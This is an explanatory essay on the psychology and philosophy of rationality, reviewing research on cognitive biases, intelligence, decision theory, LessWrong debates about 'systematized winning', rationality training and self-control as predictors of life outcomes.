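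People also tend to think that they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several biases to people and asked how prone they and the average person were to each one. Those who reported higher SAT scores had larger blind spots, although they were generally no less prone to the biases.

*The New Yorker* covered the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that this misrepresents the study. West and colleagues had written that most biases are less common among people with higher cognitive ability, and that the blind spot is unusual in being more common among them.

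Mandel and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ability test, since people may misreport their SAT scores. In two experiments with 1,057 adults in total, the correlation between test score and size of blind spot was 0.20 both times, so the higher scorer of two people would have the larger blind spot about 56% of the time. Higher scorers had larger blind spots because they rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and rated other people as more biased in the second.

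Mandel and colleagues suspect that much of the blind spot comes from the questions used to measure it. Participants first read that people in general show a certain bias, which gives them a reason to say that the average person shows it but no specific information about themselves. In the first experiment, 74% rated the average respondent's bias above the midpoint of the scale, while only 50% rated their own that high. If this explanation is right, the larger blind spots of more able people may be weak evidence about how well they know themselves.

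### The case that rationality is mostly intelligence

Most of the low correlations come from single tasks given to university students. Short tasks are unreliable and students have a narrow range of ability, so the two corrections from the dispute over job performance matter here too. Suppose a bias task with a reliability of 0.5 correlates with IQ at 0.30 among students. Correcting for the task's unreliability raises the correlation to 0.42. If IQ varies 1.5 times as much in the population as among the students, correcting for that too raises it to 0.57. Stanovich and West reply that even with corrected correlations, a person's intelligence and rationality can differ greatly. The corrections also make no difference for myside bias, because a correlation of zero stays at zero when multiplied.

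Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tried to avoid both problems. They tested 331 adults aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the surrounding city of Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. The participants took ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality:

- In the stereotype task, they read a description that sounded like a man, drawn at random from a group of, say, 996 women and 4 men, and decided which sex the person was more likely to be.
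- The diagnostic task used problems like the disease test above.
- In the conjunction task, they read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because it includes the first.
- In the card task, they chose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people look for confirmation by turning over an even number, but only an A or an odd number could prove the rule false.

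The table shows how each task correlated with scores on matrix puzzles. The last column corrects for the unreliability of both tests.

| Task | Reliability | Correlation with matrix puzzles | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Conjunction | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Cards | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Diagnostic | 0.44 | −0.32 | −0.54 |

On the diagnostic task, more able people gave less accurate answers. Burgoyne and colleagues think the questions may have been confusing, since some left out how often the test gives a false positive. They dropped this task from the main analysis.

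They then estimated what the other three tasks had in common, and did the same for the ability tests. Random error in one test isn't shared with the others, so in theory this method removes it. The factors for rationality and general intelligence correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29% of their variance. A model that treated them as a single factor fitted the data much worse. For comparison, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve new problems by reasoning) correlated at 0.85 with the ability to control one's attention.

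This result contradicts the view that rationality and intelligence are the same thing, but it shows a much closer link between them than Stanovich's figures for single tasks suggest. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, by Stanovich's group, says that rational thinking depends partly on intelligence and partly on dispositions such as a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. That position is compatible with a sizeable correlation. It would be hard to defend only if rationality tests had nothing in common apart from intelligence.

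Burgoyne and colleagues found that the three tasks still had something in common after they removed general intelligence. This shared factor mostly reflected skill with probabilities, which people can learn in a statistics course, and similar question formats may have contributed to it, so it isn't clear that it was a disposition to stop and think. In an earlier study that they cite, thinking dispositions explained only 3% of the variance in rationality after SAT scores were taken into account. Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016) offer a more specific account in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences*. Among their 250 participants, those who did better on bias tasks tended to reason better, to be less confident in their answers and to want more certainty before deciding. Burgoyne and colleagues report that these three traits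 fully explained why the tasks correlated.

Critics also question the tests of rationality. *Overemphasized "g"* argues that measures of bias must meet the same standards as intelligence tests, including satisfactory reliability, before researchers can call rationality a separate ability. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* reports that nearly all studies of how rationality is structured have used some unreliable tasks and too few of the known biases. Sometimes the answer scored as correct is debatable. One stereotype question describes a man who works on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and says he comes from a group in which people in farmhouses greatly outnumber people in condos. If the description is about 300 times as likely to fit a condo-dweller, and farmhouse-dwellers are about 332 times as numerous, he is almost equally likely to live in either.

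Stanovich's own test supports the critics in one respect. He and his colleagues built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests, to measure a "rationality quotient" alongside IQ. Burgoyne and colleagues report that its total score correlated at 0.695 with a short test of vocabulary and analogies. Single tasks correlate with ability at only 0.20 to 0.35, but a total over many tasks can correlate more strongly because the peculiarities of each task largely cancel out. For example, if 20 tasks each correlate with ability at 0.30 and with one another at 0.15, their total will correlate with ability at 0.68.

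The same arithmetic may apply to people's lives. Intelligence may help little with any one tempting mistake but help a good deal over hundreds of decisions. The correlation for a single task is more relevant to Paulos's decision about whether to buy more WorldCom shares. Some mistakes may also matter far more than others, in which case the total across decisions would be a poor guide to how a life turns out.

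### Whether rational thinking predicts how people fare

Stanovich and West link irrational thinking to bad investments, poor medical decisions and parents' failure to vaccinate their children. These examples show that such errors are harmful, but not that a rationality test can predict who will make them, or that it can do so better than an IQ test.

Psychologists measure "decision-making competence" with a set of decision tasks. As Burgoyne and colleagues recount, Parker and Fischhoff found in 2005 that adolescents with low competence were more likely to be delinquent. In a 2015 study of adults, low scorers were more likely to have gone bankrupt or had other bad outcomes. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) compared competence with an inventory of bad outcomes that can follow from poor decisions. Competence correlated at 0.61 with scores on matrix puzzles, but it still predicted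 the outcomes after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

That is the pattern Stanovich would expect, but it has other possible explanations. Poverty can lead to both worse schooling and more bankruptcies, so low competence may not have caused the bad outcomes. Controlling for intelligence is also difficult, because no single test measures it perfectly. Suppose that decision-making competence has no effect of its own, and that intelligence correlates at 0.30 with avoiding bad outcomes, at 0.80 with the puzzle scores and at 0.75 with the competence scores. The two tests will then correlate at 0.60, close to the real figure. After controlling for the puzzle scores, competence will still correlate at about 0.10 with avoiding bad outcomes, because the competence test partly measures intelligence that the puzzles missed. Using several intelligence tests, as Burgoyne and colleagues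 did, would make this error smaller.

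## Whether truer beliefs lead to better results

Even if rational thinking is a separate ability, having more of it might not help people get what they want. Whether it does depends partly on the standard of rationality, because a person can meet some standards without achieving anything.

### Coherent plans that fail

Philosophers often start with means-end coherence. People are means-end incoherent if they intend an end, believe they will achieve it only if they now intend a certain means, and don't intend that means. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes this requires getting on their bike now, but doesn't intend to get on it.

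This definition of incoherence is narrow. Someone who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly isn't incoherent if they could go by sea. A new student who intends to earn a doctorate can be coherent without yet intending to hand in the final paperwork. Real cases of incoherence may therefore be very rare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

The shopper can resolve the conflict by intending to get on the bike, giving up on shopping today, or ceasing to believe that the bike is necessary. Philosophers who accept all three options do so because coherence could otherwise require immoral intentions. If a ruler intends to stay in power and believes this requires intending to kill a rival, a rule that always demanded adopting the means would require the ruler to intend murder. Under a rule that allows all three options, the ruler can give up power instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia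 of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out the objection that the three don't seem equally rational. Dropping the belief about the means seems worse than the other two, and dropping the end can look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

Coherence can't guarantee success, because people can restore it by abandoning their goal. Someone who gives up on medical school is just as coherent as someone who sits the entrance exam.

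Coherent people can have wildly false beliefs. Kiesewetter and Worsnip discuss a man called Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If Ali also believes that he can't fly, his beliefs contradict one another. He would be more coherent if he believed he could fly, but he is safer near an open window if he believes, correctly, that he can't.

Decision theory sets a more demanding standard. An agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which measures how much the agent wants it, and estimates how likely each action is to bring it about. The expected utility of an action *a* is

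EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, and Σ sums over all possible outcomes. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest total. This rule lets the agent weigh all its aims together and compare means that might not work, whereas means-end coherence concerns one end and a means that the agent thinks necessary.

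A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (2009) describes a bet on two hidden dice. The player wins $100 if the total is below 5 and loses $10 if it is above 5. Assume that nothing happens on exactly 5 and every dollar matters equally to the player. The chance of winning is 6/36 and of losing 26/36, so the bet is worth $9.44 on average. A rational player accepts it, even though they will lose 72% of the time.

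Now suppose the player can look at one of the dice before deciding. The player should decline if it shows 4, 5 or 6, which raises the average gain from $9.44 to $14.17 a game, so the look is worth $4.72. If the die shows 1, 2 or 3, the player accepts, as they would have without looking. The knowledge improves results only when it changes the player's choice, and even then only on average. A player who sees a 3 should accept, but will still lose two times in three.

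Evidence can also mislead people, as a gin label on the bottle would have misled the woman who mixed petrol with her tonic.

### Whether believing well is only a means

True beliefs usually help people make decisions, which might seem to be the only reason to follow the evidence. Some philosophers hold that epistemic rationality is just instrumental rationality applied to the goals of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. This view would explain why people ought to follow the evidence by appealing only to their goals, not to any independent duties.

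The philosopher Thomas Kelly attacked this view in 2003. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a seminar handout, reconstructs the argument, which one can put in four steps:

1. If epistemic rationality is only a means to a person's goals, evidence gives them a reason to believe something only when believing the truth about it serves one of those goals.
2. Everyone has many topics on which the truth serves none of their goals.
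3. People can still have good evidence, and so good reason to believe something, about those topics.
4. So epistemic rationality is more than a means to a person's goals.

Kelly has no goal of knowing whether Bertrand Russell was right-handed, or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. He wants to avoid learning the ending of a film he hasn't seen. But if a friend gives it away, Kelly has as much reason to believe the friend as a curious person would.

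Defenders of the view can reply that Kelly does want the truth about the film but wants a surprise more. That doesn't explain the case of Humphrey's siblings, where no other goal competes with the truth. They can also say that a trivial truth may support a useful one. This is sometimes so, but Kelly denies that it always is. Or they can say that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, so anyone who has a belief takes on that aim. Kelly answers that hearts aim to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a heart has that aim.

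A defender could also justify the general habit of following the evidence, because it saves people from having to work out in advance which truths will be useful. But a good reason to have a habit isn't always a reason to act on it in a particular case, so the habit's usefulness doesn't explain why Kelly should believe his friend about the film. If Kelly is right, rational belief and useful belief are different things, and only experience can show how often a belief is both.

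### When the truth seems not to pay

Some truths are useless. The philosopher Stephen Grimm imagines someone who idly and carelessly counts the motes of dust on a desk and concludes that there are eighteen. We can criticise this belief as little more than a guess, even though getting the number right seems to have no value. These judgments seem to conflict only if we confuse two choices: what to believe on the evidence one has, and how much evidence to collect. A careful recount would give the person a better belief but waste their time. Similarly, a dice player who pays $5 for a look worth $4.72 will have truer beliefs but worse results.

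The same distinction applies to unwelcome medical odds. Suppose a patient has a 5% chance of being cured by a harsh treatment. If no decision depends on the number and it would only cause distress, the patient can reasonably choose not to ask. But if they have to choose between the harsh treatment and a gentler one, wrongly believing that the chance is 50% could lead them to choose the harsh one and lose their last good months. And once a doctor has told them the figure, the fact that a higher one would be more comforting is no evidence that it is true. Kelly had already asked whether the expected consequences of holding a belief can affect how rational it is, in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes* (2002).

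Overconfidence is a harder case because expecting to succeed can change the chances of success. For example, a saleswoman might make $100 on each sale and spend $8 worth of time on each call. She has two lists of customers. Overconfidence doubles her estimate of her chances of making a sale, but it also makes her more persuasive, which raises her real chances by a fifth.

| | Good list | Poor list |
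|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale if she judges accurately | 10% | 5% |
| Her profit per customer | $2 | $0 (she doesn't call) |
| Chance she expects if overconfident | 20% | 10% |
| Her real chance if overconfident | 12% | 6% |
| Her profit per customer | $4 | −$2 |

Overconfidence doubles her profit on the good list, but it also leads her to call people she should have left alone. If the lists are equally long, the gain and the loss cancel out. Overconfidence will help someone who has already committed to a task more than someone still choosing one.

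A false belief can also help when the believer rarely has to act on it. *If epistemic and instrumental rationality strongly conflict* suggests that false beliefs about abstract, distant matters may serve people's immediate interests. For example, a mistaken view about foreign policy may do an individual voter almost no harm and help them get on with their friends.

People shouldn't necessarily try to believe useful falsehoods, because choosing one well requires an accurate idea of what it will do for them. Raymond Arnold, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, accepts in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* that false beliefs may be rational for some people. But he warns that groups which make a habit of adopting them become less able to tell whether they are succeeding.

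### "Systematized winning"

LessWrong's users study reasoning partly in the hope of making better decisions, and they have argued for years about whether it works. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, wrote that "rationalists should win". *Rationality is Systematized Winning* explains that the phrase came from a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

In the puzzle, a being called Omega offers someone two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the person would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Omega has been right 99 times out of 100. If it remains that accurate, people who take only box B will average $990,000, and people who take both will average $11,000. Yet according to Yudkowsky, most philosophers and decision theorists favour taking both. Omega has already set the contents of the boxes, so taking both gives the person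 $1,000 more whatever is in box B.

Yudkowsky rejects that reasoning. He thinks that if supposedly irrational people predictably do better, we should reconsider what counts as rational. He meant this as a test for methods of reasoning, and complained that readers took it as a promise that anyone who called themselves a rationalist would succeed.

Several readers objected that this blurs the difference between expected and actual results. Another replied that people use that difference to defend their ruined plans. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote more cautiously that how much people are winning is a sanity check on their claims to have been rational. This check is much more reliable when people make many similar decisions. After one game of dice, most sensible players are behind, but after 100 games fewer than one in 100 are. The check is less reliable for choices such as a career or a spouse, which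 most people make too few times for luck to even out.

### Alexander's doubts and the replies

Six days after Yudkowsky's post, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that advanced training in rationality has little practical benefit for an intelligent person who already knows some science, though he accepted that ordinary good sense helps a great deal. When another user asked LessWrong's readers how such training had helped them, only a handful answered, and most of the benefits they reported weren't practical. Alexander also saw no sign that successful people tended to have studied rationality formally.

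He guessed that the correlation between such training and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. At 0.1, the better-trained of two people would be the more successful 53% of the time. He thought that weakness of will held people back more than poor reasoning did, and that most people already reason well enough about their own affairs, just as a good pool player can play without solving equations. His evidence is thin, consisting of a few replies to an online question, his reading of history and his own experience, but the evidence on the other side was no better.

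A common reply is that rationality helps only when other things are equal. Money, health, intelligence and hard work matter too, so a rational person who lacks them may do worse than an irrational person who has them. This is surely true, and it explains how rationality could have a real benefit despite a low correlation with good results. But to show that the benefit exists, one would have to compare people who are alike in those other ways.

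Falkovich (2019), in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?*, argued that Alexander was wrong to treat a correlation of 0.1 as small. Falkovich used a survey of readers of Alexander's blog, about a quarter of whom had come to it from LessWrong. The correlation between coming from LessWrong and income was −0.01. When Falkovich added 25% to the income of every LessWrong reader, the correlation rose only to 0.02, because incomes vary so much for other reasons. To reach 0.1, those readers' incomes would have had to triple. The survey could therefore easily miss a benefit that individuals would value highly, but it doesn't show that such a benefit exists.

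The two also disagreed about Bitcoin, which LessWrong users were discussing in 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents. Of the readers who had come from LessWrong, 15% later said they had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% said they had made more than $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C for missing the opportunity. Falkovich gave it an A because he estimated that at most 1% of Americans had made more than $1,000 this way. Neither grade is much evidence of how well the community reasoned, because people who spend a lot of time on technical websites were more likely to hear about Bitcoin early, and a single bet, however profitable, isn't enough to distinguish good judgement from luck.

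### Where rationality should help most

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered a way to reconcile these views in *When is rationality useful?* (2019) by dividing success into doing useful things and avoiding mistakes. He thinks rationality mainly helps with the second. It can stop someone from procrastinating all day, but it won't do much to help them work productively for 12 hours a day, which takes a strong work ethic and a passion for the subject.

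On this account, rationality is least useful where mistakes do little harm and people learn quickly from them, as in chess, or where success takes years of devoted practice, as in music. It is most useful where a mistake could be disastrous, or where people get no sign that they have gone wrong, as in philosophy. It can also partly replace a community of critics, since people are usually harder on others' ideas than on their own. Ngo thinks that in most research a few excellent ideas matter far more than the number of bad ones, so avoiding mistakes is less important.

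Ngo calls this model "very leaky" and supports it with examples rather than measurements. The model does fit the dice game, where looking at one die helps only by stopping the player from making a bad bet.

Arnold similarly thinks rationality matters most where information is scarce and common wisdom is inadequate. Ngo lists entrepreneurship among the fields where rationality helps least, because entrepreneurs face so many unpredictable complications, but Arnold thinks rationality is useful there, because founders have to outperform many competitors who have all heard the same advice. Researchers can test whether rationality helps founders by training some and not others.

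### Measured effects of training

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the same community, teaches reasoning and planning techniques in four-day workshops. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared 135 participants' answers shortly before a workshop with their answers about a year later. The table shows some of the changes, measured in standard deviations, with increases as positive numbers.

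| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Solving the problem about Jack, Anne and George | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

The clearest gains were in people's descriptions of their own habits and feelings, but Keys acknowledges that participants may have learned at the workshop which answers sounded good. On the problem about Jack, Anne and George, 34% of people who saw it before the workshop answered correctly, compared with 43% of a different group who saw it afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three other tests of bias were uninformative because they failed to detect the biases in the first place. A year is also a short time to raise one's income, especially for a group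 with an average age of 27.

The study's biggest weakness is that it had no control group, so people who signed up for the workshop might have improved anyway. Keys offers some evidence against this. The gap between the two surveys ranged from about six months to a year and a half. If people were improving steadily by themselves, those with longer gaps should have improved more, but they hadn't. But people may still have signed up at a low point and soon recovered. In *Comment reply*, Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, concludes that CFAR made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with difficult problems.

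Trials with new businesses provide much stronger evidence. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, researchers gave 116 Italian startups ten sessions of training on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. They also taught a randomly chosen group to work like scientists, by predicting how their ideas would perform and testing those predictions rigorously. Both groups had the same number of sessions, so extra attention can't explain a difference between them.

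The same team later ran the experiment on a larger scale. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports on four randomised trials with 759 firms. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of an earlier draft, firms with the scientific training earned about €6,500 more on average than the others, which is large relative to the whole sample's average of €15,538. But many firms earned nothing and revenue varied widely, so a few successful firms may account for much of the difference.

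These results favour Arnold's view of business over Ngo's, but they also support Ngo's idea that good reasoning works largely by preventing mistakes. Firms with the training were more likely to change their strategy once or twice, and less likely to keep the original plan or change it repeatedly. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that the training made founders search more efficiently and choose their ideas more carefully. The training covered one kind of decision, and the trials don't show whether founders also became better at other kinds, such as choosing a pension or a spouse.

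The trained founders were also more likely to abandon their idea. Those who did failed at their original goal, but if the idea was bad, giving it up early left them with more time and money for something else.

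## Agency and the willingness to act

Founders who enrol on a training course are already acting on a goal, while many people never act on theirs. The third premise of the argument that intelligence helps people achieve their goals is that people use the capacity they have, and whether they do depends on their agency.

People use "agency" to mean at least four things: having a real goal, starting to act on it, persisting, and believing that action can work. Suppose an accountant often talks about opening a restaurant but never does. The restaurant may be only a daydream. The accountant may want it but never look for premises, or may start and then give up when the first bank refuses a loan. Or they may assume that nothing they do will work. A clever accountant would write a better business plan but still wouldn't open the restaurant in any of these cases. Agency doesn't guarantee success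 either. Paulos wanted to beat the market, started, persisted and believed it would work, but he lost a large sum.

### The steps people skip

In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon asks why most people pursue their goals far less effectively than they could if they looked for better methods. Her example, borrowed from another LessWrong user, is a man who wants only to become the best comedian ever and make a living from it. He tries to improve by watching re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*.

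Salamon lists eight useful things that people don't do automatically. The comedian could apply them like this:

| What people don't do automatically | What the comedian could do |
|---|---|
| Ask what they are trying to achieve | Decide what kind of comedy he wants to be best at |
| Ask how they could tell if they had achieved it, and track progress | Record his performances and count the laughs |
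| Become strongly curious about anything that would help | Wonder how working comedians got their first paid jobs |
| Gather that information | Ask ten of them |
| Test many methods, including unfamiliar ones | Try writing alone, writing with a partner and improvising |
| Put most of their remaining effort into what works best | Keep writing with a partner if that gets the most laughs |
| Make sure the goal is really theirs, and settle doubts in advance | Decide whether he would accept the late nights and travel |
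| Use their surroundings and company to stay motivated | Book a weekly slot with friends who would notice if he stopped |

Instead, he remembers his goal and picks an activity that feels connected to it. Salamon thinks most people do this most of the time. They have goals in the limited sense that they talk about them, choose activities that seem to fit, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed with the result. A follow-up essay, *Humans are not automatically strategic, inner work edition* (2026), gives the example of someone who says they want to learn Chinese and downloads Duolingo, a language app.

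Salamon argues that people often fail to pursue their goals effectively because most ways of pursuing a goal don't work, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people strongly towards the few that do. Similarly, an eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Salamon sees no need to add a hidden fear of success to the explanation.

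Salamon guesses that perhaps 5% of people could understand why the eight steps are useful if someone pointed them out. But understanding the steps doesn't make anyone carry them out. Salamon knows that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and that ice cream is unhealthy, but this knowledge doesn't automatically change what she feels drawn to do. Stanovich similarly distinguishes between having a mental capacity and being disposed to use it. One of Salamon's readers complained that the most popular comments on the essay debated how intelligent people are, and that few proposed ways to become more strategic.

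Skipping a step isn't always a mistake. Gathering information takes time, and someone with a dozen minor goals can't run experiments on all of them. People may also want their goals less than they say. If the man mainly enjoys cartoons and likes to think of himself as a future comedian, he is already getting what he wants. This makes Salamon's claim hard to test, because one can always say that a person who skips the steps never really had the goal.

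Another of her examples is that many people type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing course. Someone who types for two hours a day and becomes 25% faster would save 24 minutes a day, enough to make up the time spent on a 20-hour course in 50 days. This example is harder to explain away, because almost anyone who types that much would want the time back, whatever their other goals.

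### Weakness of will

A person can also work out what to do and still not do it. Philosophers call it "weakness of will" or *akrasia* when someone freely and knowingly does one thing while judging that another would be better. For example, someone decides they ought to spend the evening on a job application, has the time and energy for it, and watches television instead.

This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks that reasoning settles what people do. The philosopher Donald Davidson set it out in 1970 as a conflict between three claims, which for this example are roughly:

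1. Someone who judges that it would be better to write the application wants to write it more than they want to watch television.
2. Someone who wants to write it more, and believes they are free to do either, will write it if they intentionally do either.
3. People sometimes intentionally watch television while judging that it would be better to write the application.

Each claim looks plausible, but the first two rule out the third. Socrates, in Plato's *Protagoras*, denies that anyone knowingly chooses the worse option. He argues that people overestimate nearby pleasures, much as nearby objects look bigger than distant ones. Aristotle objected that this conflicts with the plain facts, although he allowed that a weak-willed person's knowledge may be inactive at the time, like that of someone drunk or asleep. Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing what a person judges best in the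 light of all their reasons from what they judge best outright. The person watching television has judged writing best in the light of all their reasons, but has not judged it best outright.

One can also reject the first claim and accept that people's desires don't always follow their judgements. Salamon's essay suggests this, as does Duckworth (2011), who writes that people often want one thing and want to want another. If Socrates was right, weakness of will is a kind of miscalculation, and better reasoners should suffer less from it. But if desires don't always follow judgements, better reasoners may only know more precisely what they are failing to do.

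### Waiting for a larger reward

Psychologists study one source of weak will by asking people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. A common formula for it is

V = A / (1 + *k*D)

where A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and *k* measures how impatient they are. Suppose *k* is 0.1 per day, and the choice is between $60 today and $90 in ten days. The $90 is worth only 90/2 = $45 now, so the person takes the $60. But if someone had offered the same choice a month in advance, the $60 would have been worth 60/4 = $15 and the $90 would have been worth 90/5 = $18. The person would have planned to wait, then changed their mind when the $60 was within reach.

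So people can abandon a plan without learning anything new. This doesn't fully explain akrasia, because the person in the example prefers the $60 when the time comes, whereas an akratic person still thinks the other choice is better.

More intelligent people tend to be somewhat more patient. According to *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, Shamosh and Gray (2008) combined 24 studies in *Delay discounting and intelligence* and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, the tendency to value rewards less the longer they are delayed. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two people would be the more patient about 57% of the time. The link didn't depend on the type of intelligence test, but it was weaker when participants had only a chance of receiving the money they chose.

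In *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality*, Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020) doubted that this result applied to ordinary adults. More than half of the studies were of children, and others were of groups such as psychiatric patients. Only one of the three remaining studies found a significant correlation. Yeh and colleagues therefore analysed data from 1,206 American adults aged 22 to 37. In one task, participants chose between $100 today and $200 in a month. The immediate offer then fell to $50 if they took the $100, or rose to $150 if they chose to wait. Five such choices, with smaller and smaller adjustments, showed roughly what amount today they valued as much as the later $200. Participants repeated the task with delays of up to ten years and with a reward of $40,000.

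Patience correlated with the general factor of intelligence at 0.21 for the smaller reward and 0.25 for the larger one, almost exactly what Shamosh and Gray had found. After Yeh and colleagues controlled for income and education, only four of 11 mental tests still correlated with patience for both rewards, all weakly. Education may be one of the ways intelligence makes people patient, so controlling for it could remove part of the effect. Patience correlated with vocabulary, reading aloud, matrix puzzles and judging the angles of lines, but not with conscientiousness or a test of ignoring distractions, so these results don't suggest that able people are better at resisting impulses.

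The choices may partly test financial sense. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Delaying Gratification is Smart* gives the example of $1,000 now or $4,000 in ten years. Waiting amounts to earning about 15% interest a year, which is excellent for someone with savings. Someone with credit card debt at 20% would do better to take the $1,000 and pay off some of the debt. A person who can work this out will choose well without needing much willpower.

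### Whether able people are more diligent

Conscientiousness is a broad personality trait that includes being hardworking, reliable and responsible. If able people generally used their ability, one might expect them to score higher on conscientiousness. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) pooled a huge number of studies that measured both ability and personality. The table roughly matches some of the traits they examined with the four parts of agency. The correlations are corrected for measurement error.

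| Part of agency | Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | People studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having goals | Ambition | 0.06 | 46,473 |
| Starting | Avoiding procrastination | −0.05 | 2,836 |
| Persisting | Persistence | 0.04 | 27,551 |
| Persisting | Self-control | 0.01 | 36,714 |
| Believing that action will work | Locus of control | 0.23 | 56,951 |
| Several | Conscientiousness as a whole | 0.01 | 345,165 |
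| Several | Industriousness | 0.32 | 383,960 |

Most of these figures are close to zero. If ability and conscientiousness are unrelated, only a quarter of the people in the top quarter for ability will also be in the top quarter for conscientiousness, and half of very able people will be less conscientious than average. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule. The figures also don't support the opposite stereotype, that clever people are lazy.

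Industriousness is an exception, though perhaps not a reliable one. Some correlations are weaker in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, a related set of tables that leaves out the largest sample in the database. Stanek and Ones also found that industriousness correlated at only 0.03 with fluid ability, although that figure comes from just 2,080 people.

The results for conscientiousness also depend on which part of it researchers measure. *The relations between personality, components of executive functions, and intelligence* cites a study in which more intelligent people tended to be more persevering but less orderly. Studying university students can distort the results further. Suppose that ability and diligence are unrelated in the population, and that a university admits the 30% of people with the highest total of the two. Among its students, the correlation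 will be about −0.58, because those with less ability needed more diligence to get in. Real admissions follow this rule much less closely, so the distortion should be smaller. Questionnaires can also mislead because people tend to compare themselves with those around them, so a student at a demanding university may work harder than most people and still rate themselves as lazy.

Apart from industriousness, the clearest link is with locus of control, the belief that what happens to people depends on their own actions. *Learned Blankness and Expectations of Solubility* describes a similar difference, based on personal observation. Very smart people expect problems to be solvable, so they do things like tying a string to a lamp switch to turn it off from bed, while merely smart people more often assume nothing can be done. According to the essay, both groups may be right about themselves, since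 very smart people do solve more problems. But tying a string to a switch doesn't take much intelligence, so some people probably give up on problems they could solve.

### Self-control at school and in later life

Equally able people can differ greatly in diligence, and this seems to affect how well they do. In *Self-Discipline Outdoes IQ in Predicting Academic Performance of Adolescents* (2005), Angela Duckworth and Martin Seligman measured the self-discipline of 164 American eighth-graders in the autumn, using questionnaires and a test of whether they would wait for a larger sum of money. Self-discipline explained more than twice as much of the variation in final grades as IQ did.

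Part of that advantage may come from how they measured it, since the teachers who helped to rate the pupils' self-discipline also gave the grades. The pupils also all attended one magnet school, and such schools often select by ability, which makes IQ look less important. Larger bodies of research show a more modest role for diligence. *Academic Self-Concept Wins the Race* reports a correlation of 0.28 between conscientiousness and average grades, largely independent of intelligence. One of the analyses it cites also found 0.28 for grades, but only 0.13 for standardised tests. Diligent pupils hand in their homework and prepare for lessons, which earns them better grades even when they haven't learned much more than others.

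Evidence from the marshmallow test, in which a young child can have one treat now or more by waiting, has also weakened. Early studies linked waiting with later success, but Sperber and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Delay of Gratification and Adult Outcomes* that the test does not reliably predict adult functioning. This may be because the test samples only a few minutes of a child's behaviour.

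In *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety*, Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues (2011) followed 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Of those still alive at age 32, 96% took part in the follow-up. Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves had rated traits such as acting before thinking, giving up easily and having trouble waiting for a turn.

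The researchers' fact sheet, Duke University's *A gradient of childhood self-control* (2011), reports that children with lower self-control grew up to have more health problems, addictions, trouble managing money and criminal convictions, even after the researchers accounted for IQ and family social class. The pattern held across the whole range, so children with above-average self-control still did less well than those with the most. Children whose self-control improved did better as adults than their early scores predicted. Part of the link came from mistakes in adolescence, such as starting to smoke or leaving school without qualifications, but people who avoided those mistakes still did worse if they had little self-control as children.

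Moffitt and colleagues also compared about 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially at 12. The twins' shared home can't explain this, but non-identical twins differ genetically and can have different illnesses, either of which might affect both self-control and later behaviour. In *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life*, Daly, Egan and colleagues (2016) found a similar general pattern among 21,132 British people whose teachers had rated their self-control in childhood. They followed some of these people until the age of 55.

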